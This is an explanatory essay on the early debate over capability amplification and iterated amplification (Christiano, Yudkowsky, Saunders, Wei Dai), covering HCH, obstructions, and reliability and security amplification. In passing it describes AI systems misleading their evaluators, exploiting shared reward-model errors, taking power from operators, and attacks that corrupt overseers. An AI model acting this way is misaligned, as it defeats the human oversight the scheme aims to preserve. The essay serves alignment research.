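# Early doubts that weak copies can compose into superhuman reasoning

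## What was capability amplification, and who doubted it?

Capability amplification is a proposed way of building a strong AI system out of many calls to a weaker one. Paul Christiano, a learning theorist who later worked on AI safety at OpenAI, described it in October 2016. A person takes a question that is too hard for a limited but well-behaved reasoner, gives pieces of it to many copies of that reasoner, and combines their answers. A developer then trains a faster system to produce the combined answers directly, and copies of that system are used in the next round. Christiano hoped that enough rounds would lead to AI far beyond human ability that still tried to do what people wanted.

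Between 2016 and 2018, a small circle of researchers argued over capability amplification in blog posts and comment threads. They doubted that limited reasoners, each working for a short time, could add up to a superhuman one, or that the group would keep its members' good intentions.

### Improving a policy instead of writing down a goal

Machine learning needs a training signal, a way to measure how well a system is doing. A program can compute the score in a game of Go, and a person can demonstrate or grade many everyday tasks. But some tasks are too complicated for anyone to perform or grade as a whole. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives designing a transit system and securing a large computer network as examples. Developers can use a simpler measure that roughly tracks the real aim, but Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei warn in *Supervising strong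 learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) that such a proxy can lead to poor performance or misaligned behaviour.

In 2016, Christiano argued for capability amplification by elimination. A system that only imitates people will not improve on human abilities, and one that only takes actions that look good to people will not improve on human judgement. Simple goals, such as minimising the probability that a bridge falls down, leave out most of what people care about. Specifying everything they care about precisely would be a massive project, and many of the consequences that matter lie years or decades away, too late to be useful in training. Christiano thought the most plausible rival was inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour, but that it left hard philosophical problems open and would probably need something like amplification anyway.

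Christiano therefore looked for a step that turns any policy into a better one, instead of trying to define a good policy. A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. Capability amplification uses many calls to a weak policy, A, plus time and tools, to implement a better policy, A⁺. "Better" means that people would be happier with A⁺ in the situations that might arise in practice. A⁺ can take much longer to run than A. In Christiano's illustrative figures, a run of A takes one second and the process that implements A⁺ takes a day, which leaves room for 86,400 runs of A one after another and many more in parallel.

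His worked example is deliberately small. Someone asks A, a question-answering system, whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, and A answers "I don't know." H, the human overseer whose judgement the system imitates or calls on at each step, then asks A how to quantify solubility in water. A replies that one measures how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. H next asks about each substance, and A answers that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar. H compares the two figures and answers that sugar is about six times more soluble than salt.

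That last sentence is the output of A⁺. A supplied the facts, while H did the decomposition (splitting the task into subtasks that can be done separately and recombined) and the final comparison. This example is easier than the disputed cases because A could handle every piece and H could see the whole problem at once.

Christiano also considered starting the procedure from ∅, a policy that never does anything. Amplifying it gives ∅⁺, which is H working alone with whatever tools are available. Amplifying again gives ∅⁺⁺, which is H with access to ∅⁺, and so to other copies of H. Every later stage expands in the same way into a simple computation in which H does all the thinking. That computation soon becomes impractical to run. If each person asks three questions, a tree with ten levels below the first person has 59,049 people in its lowest level alone.

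Distillation is meant to replace the slow amplified group with a fast model. A developer trains the model to reproduce the group's behaviour, then uses it as the new A. Iterated amplification alternates between amplification and distillation. In the version that OpenAI described, people first demonstrate very small tasks, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious, and a model learns to do them. People then break slightly larger tasks into pieces that the model can handle. For example, they split "Defend a collection of servers and routers" into questions about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The solutions become training data for a model that does the larger tasks without human help, and the cycle repeats with still larger tasks.

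AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned in a similar loop. It searched ahead through possible moves, trained a network to reproduce the results of the search, and then searched again with the better network. Iterated amplification has no outside score like the one Go's rules provide, so it must build its training signal from how the human handles small pieces of a task. If amplification raises ability by *a* and the trained model loses *d* in copying the group, progress continues only while *a* is larger than *d*.

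### HCH and meta-execution

HCH is the idealised limit of this process. In January 2016, Christiano described it by imagining a person called Hugh, who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. The name is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", suggested by Eliezer Yudkowsky. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the copies never produce an answer. HCH can work if he answers what he can and splits the rest into parts. Given a mathematical conjecture, for example, he might name three lemmas that would prove it and hand each to a copy, who does the same again. Nobody can build HCH, because it would require an unlimited number of identical people. But both sides of the argument can still discuss what it could do, because any task that HCH cannot do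 is also beyond amplification.

Meta-execution is a more concrete scheme for organising the copies that limits how much each one sees. Its basic object is a message, made of text and pointers to other messages or to agents. A copy might be asked what an agent in state [red] should do after receiving input [blue], where the bracketed words stand for material the copy has not seen. It can follow a pointer, create a new agent, send a message to an agent, or finish by replying, and each look or message uses up part of a fixed budget. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* explains the need for pointers with the example of sorting a list of a million elements. No single person could take in the list, but a person can refer to it and ask others about its parts. Christiano called an input that makes an agent stop behaving cooperatively an attack. He also hoped that a group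 whose members see only fragments would be harder to attack than any one of them, an aim he called security amplification.

### Becoming capable and staying aligned

Christiano used the word "aligned" narrowly. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) he defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants, whether or not it succeeds. An assistant who buys you apples, believing that you like them, is aligned with you even if you prefer oranges. More knowledge would make the assistant better at the job but not more aligned. On the podcast AXRP (2021) he called the same property "intent alignment".

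Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) describes a corrigible AI as one that helps people find out whether they built the right AI, correct their mistakes, stay informed, avoid unpleasant surprises and keep control of their resources. An AI could be aligned but not corrigible, he argued, if it correctly pursued a person's long-term values but took power away from that person in the short term to pursue them faster. Corrigibility mattered to amplification because he expected values to drift a little from one round to the next. A group that remained corrigible would keep trying to notice and repair the drift, so the developers would not need to transmit human values perfectly at every step.

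The proposal depends on two separate claims, that the amplified group becomes very capable and that it stays aligned.

A group can stay aligned and still achieve very little. Suppose every member sincerely tries to help with a physics problem, but nobody can find a way to divide it into parts that each member has time to finish. The group returns a poor answer or none. It hasn't acted against the user's wishes, but the method has failed by Christiano's standard. In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), he said he wanted an aligned version of each powerful AI technique that works nearly as well as the original. If the safe version were much weaker, developers would have a strong reason to use the unsafe one.

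A group can also become powerful without its members' intentions guiding what it does. Suppose its members list an enormous number of plans, score each one, and adopt the plan with the highest score. No member does anything wrong, but the winning plan may have scored well because it misleads whoever does the scoring. Christiano granted that capability alone is the easier half of the problem. In the discussion of the prize, he wrote that if nobody cared about alignment, the group could simply run a huge search and distil the results. This process would have the same structure as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. He thought the difficulty was getting the benefit of such a search without harmful optimisation.

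A group's ability to solve hard problems and its alignment must therefore be shown separately. The two aims may even conflict. Christiano noted at the start, in his description of HCH, that a cautious human makes for a weaker system but one more likely to serve that human's interests.

### The critics and the $10,000 prize

Christiano published his accounts of capability amplification on 2 October 2016 and security amplification on 26 October. He had his own doubts about capability amplification, calling it less tractable than the other research problems he had outlined and conceding that it might turn out to be the original alignment problem in another form. He also asked readers to look for obstructions, meaning dividing lines between policies that amplification cannot move a policy across.

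Most of the detailed criticism dates from the spring of 2018. On 8 March, in *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano offered at least $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, with a deadline of 20 April. He already knew of many possible problems, so he wanted critics to take one, try the natural repairs, and show that the repairs kept failing. In the comments he added that he did not expect a mathematical proof alone to be convincing, because so much depends on how one formalises the question.

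He announced three winners on 8 May:

- Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also wrote about AI safety and decision theory, received $5,000 for *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) and the surrounding discussion, on the difficulty of learning corrigibility in small pieces.
- Eric Langlois received $3,000 for a comment arguing that security amplification is harder than it looks.
- William Saunders received $2,000 for a clear explanation of a design constraint that would make people less optimistic about the scheme. His later staff profile, *William Saunders*, lists work at Google, at Ought and on OpenAI's alignment team.

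Two other critics were not on the winners' list. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) on 10 April. Christiano replied there that if corrigibility is a useful concept at all, it "has definitely not been pinned down yet". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of safe AI, had written up his objections on 16 March and later published them with Christiano's replies inserted. Overall, he thought Christiano could answer each objection separately, but that the answers seemed to make other difficulties worse. He saw no single concrete set-up in which the whole scheme worked.

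The prize announcement contains Christiano's own list of obstacles that he thought might kill the approach:

- Important parts of thinking may be too big to learn safely from a human and yet impossible to decompose safely. Security amplification might fail for a related reason.
- Amplification has to do demanding things, such as producing a world model that is as good as its rivals' and still lets an amplified human notice incorrigible behaviour. A closer look at these demands may show that the method does not avoid the fundamental problems MIRI studies. It would then need a much deeper understanding of how effective thinking works.
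- Amplification may magnify some kinds of error, or some kinds of harmful optimisation, that nobody can easily control or study in advance.
- Corrigibility may be an incoherent idea. It may also be too hard to learn, give less protection against prediction errors than Christiano was counting on, or disappear under amplification.
- It may be impossible to guarantee safety properties in the worst case, as opposed to the average case.
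- Informed oversight may be impossible even if amplification works well. This is the task of giving a stronger overseer enough insight into the system in training to tell when its behaviour is dangerous.

Most of these concern alignment. Only the first two bear directly on whether the group can become capable, and both also involve safety. Christiano worried more that no *safe* decomposition would work than that no decomposition would work at all.

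Christiano also accepted most of Yudkowsky's account of the difficulties, but the two disagreed about how much those difficulties counted against the scheme. Yudkowsky thought that together they ruled out building an aligned and powerful AI this way unless its builders already had an aligned superintelligence. He was still excited by the thinking behind the scheme and recommended funding it generously. Christiano replied that the alternatives, including MIRI's research on decision theory and logical uncertainty, would run into most of the same core problems, and that researchers had not yet tried to solve them directly for long enough to give up.

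## Can a group do work that none of its members understands?

In the salt-and-sugar example, H understood the whole question and knew what to ask next. The harder cases require an idea that is too big for any single worker to learn in the time allowed. Christiano thought this was the most interesting possible obstacle to capability amplification, and that ordinary ways of organising teamwork mostly fail to address it. An amplified group can't bring in a tax expert the way a company can, because it can only add more copies of the same short-lived reasoner.

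### Reachability and obstructions

Christiano's October 2016 account made the question precise. Take a class of policies that a developer can run efficiently, such as everything a ten-layer neural network can compute. Write A ⪰ B if people would be at least as happy with policy A as with policy B in any situation they think might arise. A policy C is reachable from A if either of these conditions holds:

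- A⁺ ⪰ C, so a single round of amplification already does at least as well as C.
- Some intermediate policy B in the class is reachable from A, and C is reachable from B.

A reachable policy is therefore the last in a chain of policies, each no better than the amplification of the one before it. A policy may be worse than that amplification because distillation is lossy. Ideally, every policy in the class would be reachable from ∅, the policy that does nothing.

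An obstruction divides the class of policies into a lower part, 𝓛, and a higher part, 𝓗, so that amplifying a policy in 𝓛 never produces anything as good as a policy in 𝓗. If there is any policy that ∅ cannot reach, an obstruction must exist, because the policies ∅ can reach form 𝓛 and the rest form 𝓗. Christiano wanted researchers to look for hard obstructions and then for amplification methods that get past them.

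One reader of the account pointed out a flaw in the definition: it compares policies before amplification, but a worse policy might amplify into something better than a good policy does. A chain can therefore exist even if nobody knows which policy to pick at each step.

Christiano also gave a simpler way to look for limits, which involves no AI. Under mild mathematical assumptions, repeatedly amplifying ∅ converges to a fixed policy, which he called Ω and which closely resembles HCH. Like HCH, Ω marks the limit of what amplification can reach, so if nobody can design a way for copies of one person to do a task together, amplification cannot do it either. Much of the argument therefore concerned imaginary groups of people.

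### A function that stays out of reach

Christiano gave one example in which an obstruction certainly exists. Suppose a person's brain encodes a random function *f*, which assigns 0 or 1 to every string of bits. The only way to learn the value of *f* for a string is to give that person the string, one bit per second, and then ask for the value. The amplification procedure lasts N seconds.

Suppose N is 3, so the person can take in at most three bits in three seconds. With enough copies, the developers can record *f* for both one-bit strings, all four two-bit strings and all eight three-bit strings, or 14 values in total. Then someone asks for the value of *f* on 0110. No copy can take in the fourth bit before time runs out. Splitting the string between copies doesn't help either. One can report the value for 011 and another the value for 0, but *f* is random, so those values carry no information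 about 0110. The group can only guess, and it will be right half the time.

The second round starts with a model that has learned all 14 values. The person again has three seconds, so they can supply only the same 14 values. Later rounds add nothing either.

The general argument works the same way. Let 𝓛 be the set of policies that someone could implement with a table of *f* for strings of up to N bits. The table can replace both the policy that the developers are amplifying and the person, whose part in the procedure lasts only N seconds. The amplified policy can therefore be implemented with the table alone, so it stays in 𝓛. Amplification cannot produce a policy that uses *f* on strings of N + 1 bits. If the procedure takes a day, as in Christiano's illustrative figures, N is 86,400.

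How much this matters depends on what *f* encodes. If it is only noise, losing it does no harm, because other random bits would work just as well. It might instead encode details of the person's values, a loss Christiano thought was tolerable. An agent with a crude grasp of human values could still understand that people want nothing terrible to happen, want to stay in control, and don't want their agent to fall behind its competitors. It could learn the subtler values later, but until then it would have to be especially cautious or risk doing something terrible. The worst case is that *f* encodes how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions, because an agent without *f* might then lose to one that has it.

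The example proves that amplification can have hard limits, but not that any useful human ability is beyond them. A random function has no structure by construction, whereas in arithmetic or physics, what someone learns from small cases usually helps with large ones.

### From a relativity textbook to Hessian-free optimization

Christiano also described a realistic task that worried him. Suppose H is a person who has never encountered calculus and works for only one day, and the group has to write a very good textbook on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. All the natural plans need at least one copy who understands the theory. But even the best lessons may not be able to take this person from no calculus to general relativity in a day, and the next copy starts again from the beginning.

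The group would therefore have to write the book without any member understanding its subject. The understanding would have to be spread over many copies, who would still have to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. A copy drafting a paragraph on why starlight bends near the Sun could ask other copies whether a comparison is misleading, but it wouldn't know enough to tell which comparisons need checking. Christiano wrote that this "sounds like a hard problem."

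Christiano had one encouraging precedent in mathematical proof, which connects a hard theorem to a long sequence of simple steps. A patient reader can check each step without grasping the whole. He hoped more general methods of this kind existed. He suspected that the apparently large gap in difficulty between finding an argument and checking one was superficial, because people can build arguments together far more easily once they have a reliable way to evaluate them.

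Yudkowsky raised a similar case in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), after Christiano had challenged him to name a bottleneck that the scheme could not pass. He imagined copies of an agent that each run for at most one day, start out knowing only arithmetic, and are smart enough to understand algebra by the end of the day. He asked how a system of such agents would invent Hessian-free optimization.

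Hessian-free optimization is a method of training neural networks. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its error. The first derivatives of the error show which way is downhill. The second derivatives show how the slope changes, which helps in choosing how far to step. The full table of second derivatives, called the Hessian, has an entry for every pair of weights, so a network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries. The Hessian-free method uses this information without building the table, by working out how the slope changes along one chosen direction at a time. James Martens introduced it for deep networks in 2010 and used it to train a network with ten layers.

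Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimization as his example because it has no everyday metaphor. Acceleration gives people a feel for second derivatives, but he knew of no comparable picture that would let someone without calculus use the method in an engineering design. Even if such a picture existed, he thought, someone without calculus would be very unlikely to come up with it. He granted that the example was slightly obsolete because nobody used the method any more. He was also not sure that a system of people with an IQ of 90, each living for one day, would ever come up with much easier inventions, such as fire or the wheel.

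### Understanding an idea or running a program

Under Yudkowsky's challenge, either some worker comes to understand the idea, which the one-day limit seems to rule out, or nobody does. If nobody does, the group can succeed only by following instructions that amount to a program, and the real thinking happens in that program. Yudkowsky compared the workers to an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine, a simple abstract device that can run any program by reading and writing symbols according to fixed rules. Whether the dog understands neural networks doesn't affect the result.

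In a small made-up example, three workers who know no calculus have to differentiate x³·sin x. The first worker sees only that the expression is a product, [u]·[v]. By the rule on her sheet, she must get the derivative of each part from someone else, multiply each derivative by the other part, and add the two results. The second worker receives x³, follows his sheet's rule of putting the exponent in front and lowering it by one, and replies 3x². The third looks up sin x in a table and replies cos x. The first worker writes down 3x²·sin x + x³·cos x, which is correct, though none of the three knows that a derivative is a rate of change.

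The group has done some calculus, but only because whoever wrote the sheets understood it. Yudkowsky asks where the sheets come from. If the instruction on the first sheet had wrongly been to multiply the two derivatives, the group would have returned 3x²·cos x, and nobody would have noticed.

The workers could catch this mistake with only a calculator if someone told them what a derivative is for. At x = 1 the original expression is about 0.84147, and at x = 1.001 it is about 0.84454. It rises by 0.00307 over a step of 0.001, so the slope is about 3.07. The correct formula gives 3.06 at x = 1, and the wrong one gives 1.62. A group can therefore check a method it doesn't understand, as long as it understands what the method should achieve and has a test that a worker can carry out. A new way of training neural networks has a fairly clear test, since anyone can measure whether the error falls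 faster. The relativity textbook is harder to check, because no simple measurement shows whether an explanation is good.

There is no doubt that a group can compute things that are beyond its members. In Christiano's most general scheme, the workers share a large external memory and can have programs run on it, so the group can do whatever a computer can. A tree of people could do a lot even without programs. Take any board game that cannot be drawn and must end within a fixed number of moves. A worker who knows only the rules receives a position, tries each legal move, and asks a copy whether the opponent can win from there. If the answer is ever no, the worker reports a win. The copies at the bottom of the tree see finished games and read off the result. The person at the top learns who wins with perfect play, even though nobody in the tree knows any strategy. (For a game like Go, the tree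 would be far too large to build.)

This doesn't answer Yudkowsky, because the workers in such a tree are only components, or "human transistors", as one commenter under his post called them. The workers' good sense doesn't affect what the whole tree does, so it gives no reason to trust the result. The question for amplification is whether a group can do more than its members can in some other way.

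### What AlphaGo Zero has that a group of thinkers lacks

Christiano had pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which repeatedly searches and learns from the search, as an example of amplification. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* he explained that the program learns to predict both the winner and the move it will finally choose, and uses these predictions to guide the 1,600 steps of search behind each move. In iterated amplification, the weak policy A takes the place of the move predictor, and the group of copies takes the place of the search.

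Yudkowsky thought the comparison left out what corrects AlphaGo's mistakes. Its training depends on who wins under the rules of Go, so bad judgements eventually lead to lost games. Even two players who move at random will finish a game with a winner, so a very weak early version still gets real information about which positions are good.

He contrasted this with a recurrent neural network, which repeatedly feeds its internal state back into itself. Suppose such a network plays Go, and its moves get somewhat better if it runs longer. Someone naively trying to amplify this network trains a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 steps. They then load that state into the original network, run it for another 200 steps, and train again on the result. They expect its play to keep improving because the original network was trying to win.

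But if the original network stops improving after a certain number of steps, it settles into one state or drifts among several. This procedure never compares the network's moves with the outcomes of games, so it does not measure whether play is getting better or worse. Yudkowsky concluded that amplification works only if the thing being amplified "has within itself the capability to be very smart in the limit".

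Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded than iterated amplification in general, and more likely to be stable. Alex Mennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor*, pointed out another limit to the comparison. People judge a Go program only by its ability to win, so they often don't distinguish its capability from its alignment.

AlphaGo Zero is therefore weak evidence that amplified human reasoning would keep improving. But human reasoning wouldn't necessarily get stuck as Yudkowsky's imagined network does, because people can correct some of their mistakes by noticing contradictions or repeating measurements. These checks are much less reliable than the rules of Go, and they may fail on the questions that matter most.

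### Christiano's replies

Christiano accepted that amplification cannot do better than letting a human think for arbitrarily long. He did not consider this a strong objection, because he expected humans to eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions they face, even if each human had only a short time to think.

The first half of this reply answers the objection about the stuck network if people who think for long enough get very far. Yudkowsky largely granted that they might. He thought a civilisation of long-lived Paul Christianos "could do nice things", although it might go wrong in the ways that civilisations do. But the remark about short-lived humans assumes what is in dispute. Someone who thinks about physics for ten years keeps learning, while a series of one-day workers can only leave notes for one another. As Yudkowsky understood the scheme, the working time had to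 be short because every run supplies training data, and developers could not collect enough examples if each took a month.

Commenters on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* tried to work out how little time each worker could have before a group could no longer match one person working for longer. Christiano asked one of them whether 100,000 scientists, working in sequence for a week each, really could not match a single scientist working for a year. The commenter thought they probably could, but he doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, unless they became human transistors.

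Total labour cannot explain the difference, since ten million ten-minute shifts add up to about 190 years. The commenter argued that a week, unlike ten minutes, leaves time to learn what earlier workers found, perhaps in a day or two, and then to add something. A second commenter worried that even a week might be too short for creative science and engineering, because each scientist might spend the whole week catching up and then be replaced.

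Christiano answered that no single worker has to hold all the knowledge. Workers could pass around an object such as "the theory that satisfies both {A} and {B}", with one person handling {A} and another {B}. He claimed that a group can distribute anything that people can formalise, including calculus. In his view, intuition quickly reaches conclusions that would take a long time to reach by formal steps, and the amplified group has time to take those steps. He asked the critics to name a kind of knowledge that could not be divided like this.

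This is a good answer for *using* calculus, as the rule sheets illustrate, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky's question about *inventing* something, because an inventor has to find the few useful formal steps among an enormous number of useless ones. Christiano suggested that a group could replace a stroke of insight with a brute-force search if it could evaluate the candidates. But he recognised that a powerful search might turn up a candidate that attacks the evaluator. His reply therefore turns part of the capability problem into a security problem, which someone must solve before the reply can answer the objection.

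He also proposed to settle the matter by finding simple, concrete tasks on which he and Yudkowsky would make different predictions, and then testing them. He could not test the invention of Hessian-free optimization, because developing new algorithms was far beyond machine learning in 2018. But he thought there was a good chance that people with moderate training could learn to break such a task into tiny pieces in a way that looked fair, without just acting as transistors. Ordinary people could stand in for some parts of the work, and those parts could be broken down in detail whenever a critic challenged them. He hoped for good demonstrations within one or two years.

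Two years later, a reader asked about the demonstrations, which had not appeared. Christiano said progress had been much slower than he had hoped, even on physics questions he considered easier than the original example. His proposal was a sensible way to find out who was right, but it gave sceptics no reason to expect his view to be correct.

### Universality and a small core of reasoning

Amplification needs a property that Christiano called "universality." A reasoner is universal if enough copies of it can together become arbitrarily capable. A computer processor with a small set of basic instructions can run any program, given enough time and memory. If reasoning works the same way, a group of workers who can each handle a modest range of questions can solve harder problems by adding more workers of the same ability.

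Even an "arbitrarily capable" group will fail at some tasks, including ones that individual people can do, because it lacks the facts or training. Christiano thought this might be acceptable if the group learned a good policy for using the information around it, such as the knowledge of human experts.

Christiano then asked how little a worker could know and still be universal. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, by William Saunders, describes a low-bandwidth overseer, who only processes inputs from a finite set and passes everything else along without looking at it. Christiano's example was an overseer who can respond only to the billion most common queries. Developers could in principle record a human's response to each query in a table. If the overseer is universal, consulting the table enough times would produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour with no human involved.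 Christiano called such a set of queries a core for reasoning.

If humans are universal at all, some core must exist, because every question that a person can articulate in a lifetime would together form one. Finding a *small* core is much harder, and Christiano thought it would require a better understanding of intelligence. He expected the core to be something closer to the process by which people work out answers to philosophical questions, such as which decision theory is correct, and did not expect it to contain the answers.

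He also thought that finding an explicit core was the most likely way for MIRI's style of research to prove useful. He described MIRI's traditional goal as breaking thought into steps explicit enough for transistors to carry out, such as a single logical deduction or a small change to a probability. Those steps would also have to run reasonably fast, or other AI projects would overtake the system. Amplification needs only steps that a human can carry out, and the group may be very slow.

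Christiano wrote that if amplification works well, there is about a 50 per cent chance that it will use an explicit core that people understand, and about a 50 per cent chance that it will use "a messy core learned from humans". These figures don't measure how likely amplification is to work well.

Yudkowsky later argued that reasoning in words alone is not enough for general intelligence in a reasonable amount of time. Someone who could talk through a position in Go but could not learn from playing would be missing something essential. He also doubted that a roundabout method could replace knowing how intelligence works, just as engineers did not get an aeroplane by joining many birds into a platform and then joining the platforms together. He thought that anyone who knew which small steps add up to intelligence could build an intelligent system directly.

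The aeroplane argument is stronger against an explicit core than against a messy one. Developers who copy the steps people already take don't have to know why those steps work. But if they don't know why, they have less reason to be confident that the steps are sufficient for problems nobody has solved.

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano returned to the question of whether some kinds of reasoning work but are fundamentally beyond human understanding. He defined a stricter property, "ascription universality", meant to capture the idea that a question-answering system is better informed than any particular simpler computation. If a search found a program that designs excellent training methods, a group with this property would have to know whatever the program knows, including why it ranks one design above another. The group could then run the program without being in the position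 of Yudkowsky's dog. Christiano believed that the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH has this property, but he left that question open.

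## Does splitting work into small pieces protect it from human weaknesses?

The copies in a universal group would all share the weak points of the reasoner they were copied from. Christiano expected copies of himself to work together honestly and help one another notice mistakes, but he saw two ways a copy might turn against the group. It might go wrong by chance, for example if he felt an irresistible urge to destroy the world on one day in a million. Or somebody might find an attack, such as a clever argument that persuades him to sabotage the work. Adding copies can help against chance failures, but not against an attack that works on every copy.

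### Random failures and consistent ones

Rare failures become common in large groups. If a task takes ten decisions, each with a 1 per cent chance of being bad, and any bad decision ruins the result, the group fails almost 10 per cent of the time. Repeated rounds of amplification could push the failure rate close to 100 per cent. To address this, Christiano proposed reliability amplification, which combines several agents that probably behave well into a group that is more likely to behave well.

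In his basic procedure, three copies discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the group picks at random among the most popular. Suppose each copy independently has a 1 per cent chance of being hostile. At least two are hostile only about 0.03 per cent of the time, which is an acceptable risk. Exactly one is hostile about 3 per cent of the time. If the group picked at random among all three proposals in those cases, it would fail about 1 per cent of the time overall, as often as a single copy. The vote therefore helps only if the two honest copies can recognise a good proposal more often than chance.

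Engineers use a similar method to make computers reliable, running a calculation three times and taking the majority answer. But a decision may have many right answers, unlike a calculation, which has one. Christiano imagined 99 good answers and one bad one, with each copy choosing at random. If copies with different good answers can't agree, the group has no way to single out the bad one, and its failure rate stays at 1 per cent.

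Long plans are also difficult because once the group adopts one copy's opening move, it depends on that copy to know what comes next, unless the others have worked out a shared version of the plan. The copies also need roughly equal abilities, because a hostile superintelligence would easily outmanoeuvre two humans. Criticising one another's proposals takes time away from working on the problem. Christiano thought it plausible, though far from certain, that a developer could alternate between the two kinds of amplification and gain both capability and reliability.

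An attack defeats the vote because the copies no longer fail independently. If a misleading argument persuades one copy to sabotage the group, it will persuade all ten copies that read it. Voting can also make matters worse. If an input has an independent 60 per cent chance of fooling each of three copies, it fools a majority about 65 per cent of the time.

Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, have the same problem. Combining several of them reduces errors that only some of them make, but the language model can still learn to exploit the errors they share.

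If distillation trains a model to imitate a person well, the model will also imitate that person's bad responses to threats, tricks and confusing interfaces. Training a model to win a person's approval adds another danger, because a strong search for outputs the person rates highly is likely to find the cases where their judgement is worst.

Christiano wanted to remove these inherited weaknesses over several rounds by alternating security amplification with distillation. The process would not remove weaknesses that the training itself introduced.

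### From a day's reading to a few words

At the start of October 2016, Christiano's example of a worker was a person who had a day to spend on a task and could read whatever they had time for. Later that month, his account of security amplification relied instead on meta-execution, in which workers see only fragments.

Saunders named the high-bandwidth and low-bandwidth overseers in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. A high-bandwidth overseer receives a request in ordinary language and has between 15 minutes and a day to handle it. The main requirement is that the overseer is trying to help. A low-bandwidth overseer can receive only inputs from a small fixed set, whether they are original requests or answers from other copies.

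The limit matters because a worker who has read a corrupting argument can repeat it in messages to other workers, who may then pass it on. A larger group is more exposed, since any member might be the first one corrupted. If workers can exchange only very short messages from a set that developers have checked, they may be unable to pass the argument on.

Christiano thought that a set of 10⁸ inputs, or 100 million, would probably be safe and that a set of 10³⁰ probably would not. Saunders worked out roughly how much an overseer could see at each size:

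| Kind of input | Set of 10⁸ | Set of 10³⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Arbitrary phrase from a 10,000-word vocabulary | 2 words | 7 words |
| Arbitrary string of lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |

A worker who sees two arbitrary words at a time is very different from one who spends a day with a textbook. In the discussion of *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Wei Dai warned against complacently picturing the scheme as a very large group of people thinking in the normal way. The less each worker sees, the less our intuitions about human groups apply. Saunders described how readers could become overconfident by finding the high-bandwidth version plausible and then taking Christiano's optimism as further evidence, although his optimism was mostly about the low-bandwidth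 version.

Small inputs also change what the human contributes. Since a table of responses could replace a low-bandwidth overseer, someone has to work out in advance how to handle every permitted input. Saunders wrote that humans would work out how to reason explicitly and the AI would learn from that, instead of learning to reason from humans. The workers also couldn't use any skill that depends on seeing the whole task.

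Wei Dai asked why developers should not simply program such explicit rules into a computer. Christiano's main reason, given in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, was speed. People might be able to write a procedure that works but is hopelessly slow, and iterated amplification could turn it into something competitive. He also thought that people responding to small inputs could still express far more than hand-written code.

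Saunders ended up more nervous about the approach. In a comment, he said he was unsure whether workers could be given enough information to be competent, but little enough to guarantee that the system never deliberately sought bad outcomes.

One reader proposed combining the two versions by having a high-bandwidth group design the table for a low-bandwidth one. The high-bandwidth group might be too vulnerable to run for long but safe enough for this task. In one example from the discussion, a tree of 10²⁰ workers would probably suffer a security failure, while a tree of 10¹⁵ would not and would still be large enough to finish the design. But if an attack got into the smaller tree, its workers could hide the attack in the finished table, where it might corrupt the people checking the work. The proposal is therefore useful only if the developers already have good reason to trust the smaller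 tree.

Christiano also thought it might be possible to keep high-bandwidth overseers, despite their insecurity, by training the distilled model to behave acceptably even in the worst case. A commenter on *Prize for probable problems* worried that the high-bandwidth version would look plausibly safe before the security problem was solved, and that governments and companies under pressure to compete might dismiss attacks on the overseer as an esoteric concern and deploy it.

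### How splitting a question could filter out an attack

By the spring of 2018, Christiano had sketched a quantitative argument for splitting work into small pieces. It starts from the idea that attacks on a careful person are complicated. A long message crafted to turn someone into a saboteur might succeed, but a few ordinary words are unlikely to.

Suppose we can measure the complexity of a query, meaning anything someone might ask over a text channel. Let *k*ᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one worker, and let *k*⁰ be the level below which workers can't break a query into simpler parts. If *k*⁰ is lower than *k*ᴬ, the group can split any dangerously complex query until every piece is too simple to contain an attack. Attacking the group would then take a more complex query than attacking one worker. Attacking a new group built out of such groups would take a still more complex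 query, and Christiano hoped that eventually no feasible attack would remain.

To measure complexity, he imagined asking a person to come up with queries at random by any method that isn't actively malicious. If µ(Q) is the probability that this process produces the query Q, its complexity is

*k*(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, complexity is measured in bits. A query that turns up once in 1,024 attempts has a complexity of 10 bits, and one that turns up once in about a million has a complexity of 20.

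The measure is still informative even though attackers do not choose their queries at random. A query with a complexity of 60 bits would turn up about once in 10¹⁸ random attempts, so anyone who finds it must have selected for it very strongly.

Half the time, the random process first generates another query and then picks one of the subquestions that would arise in answering it. This makes a subquestion more probable, and therefore simpler, if many different queries lead to it. For example, "When did [a] happen?" could come up in deciding whether [a] helped to cause the Great Depression or resulted from the Spanish flu.

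Suppose each query leads to N subquestions, and let Q₁, Q₂ and so on be all the queries that lead to the subquestion Q′. The process generates an intermediate query half the time. It then has probability µ(Q₁) of landing on Q₁, and a one in N chance of picking Q′ from that query's subquestions. Adding up all the routes gives

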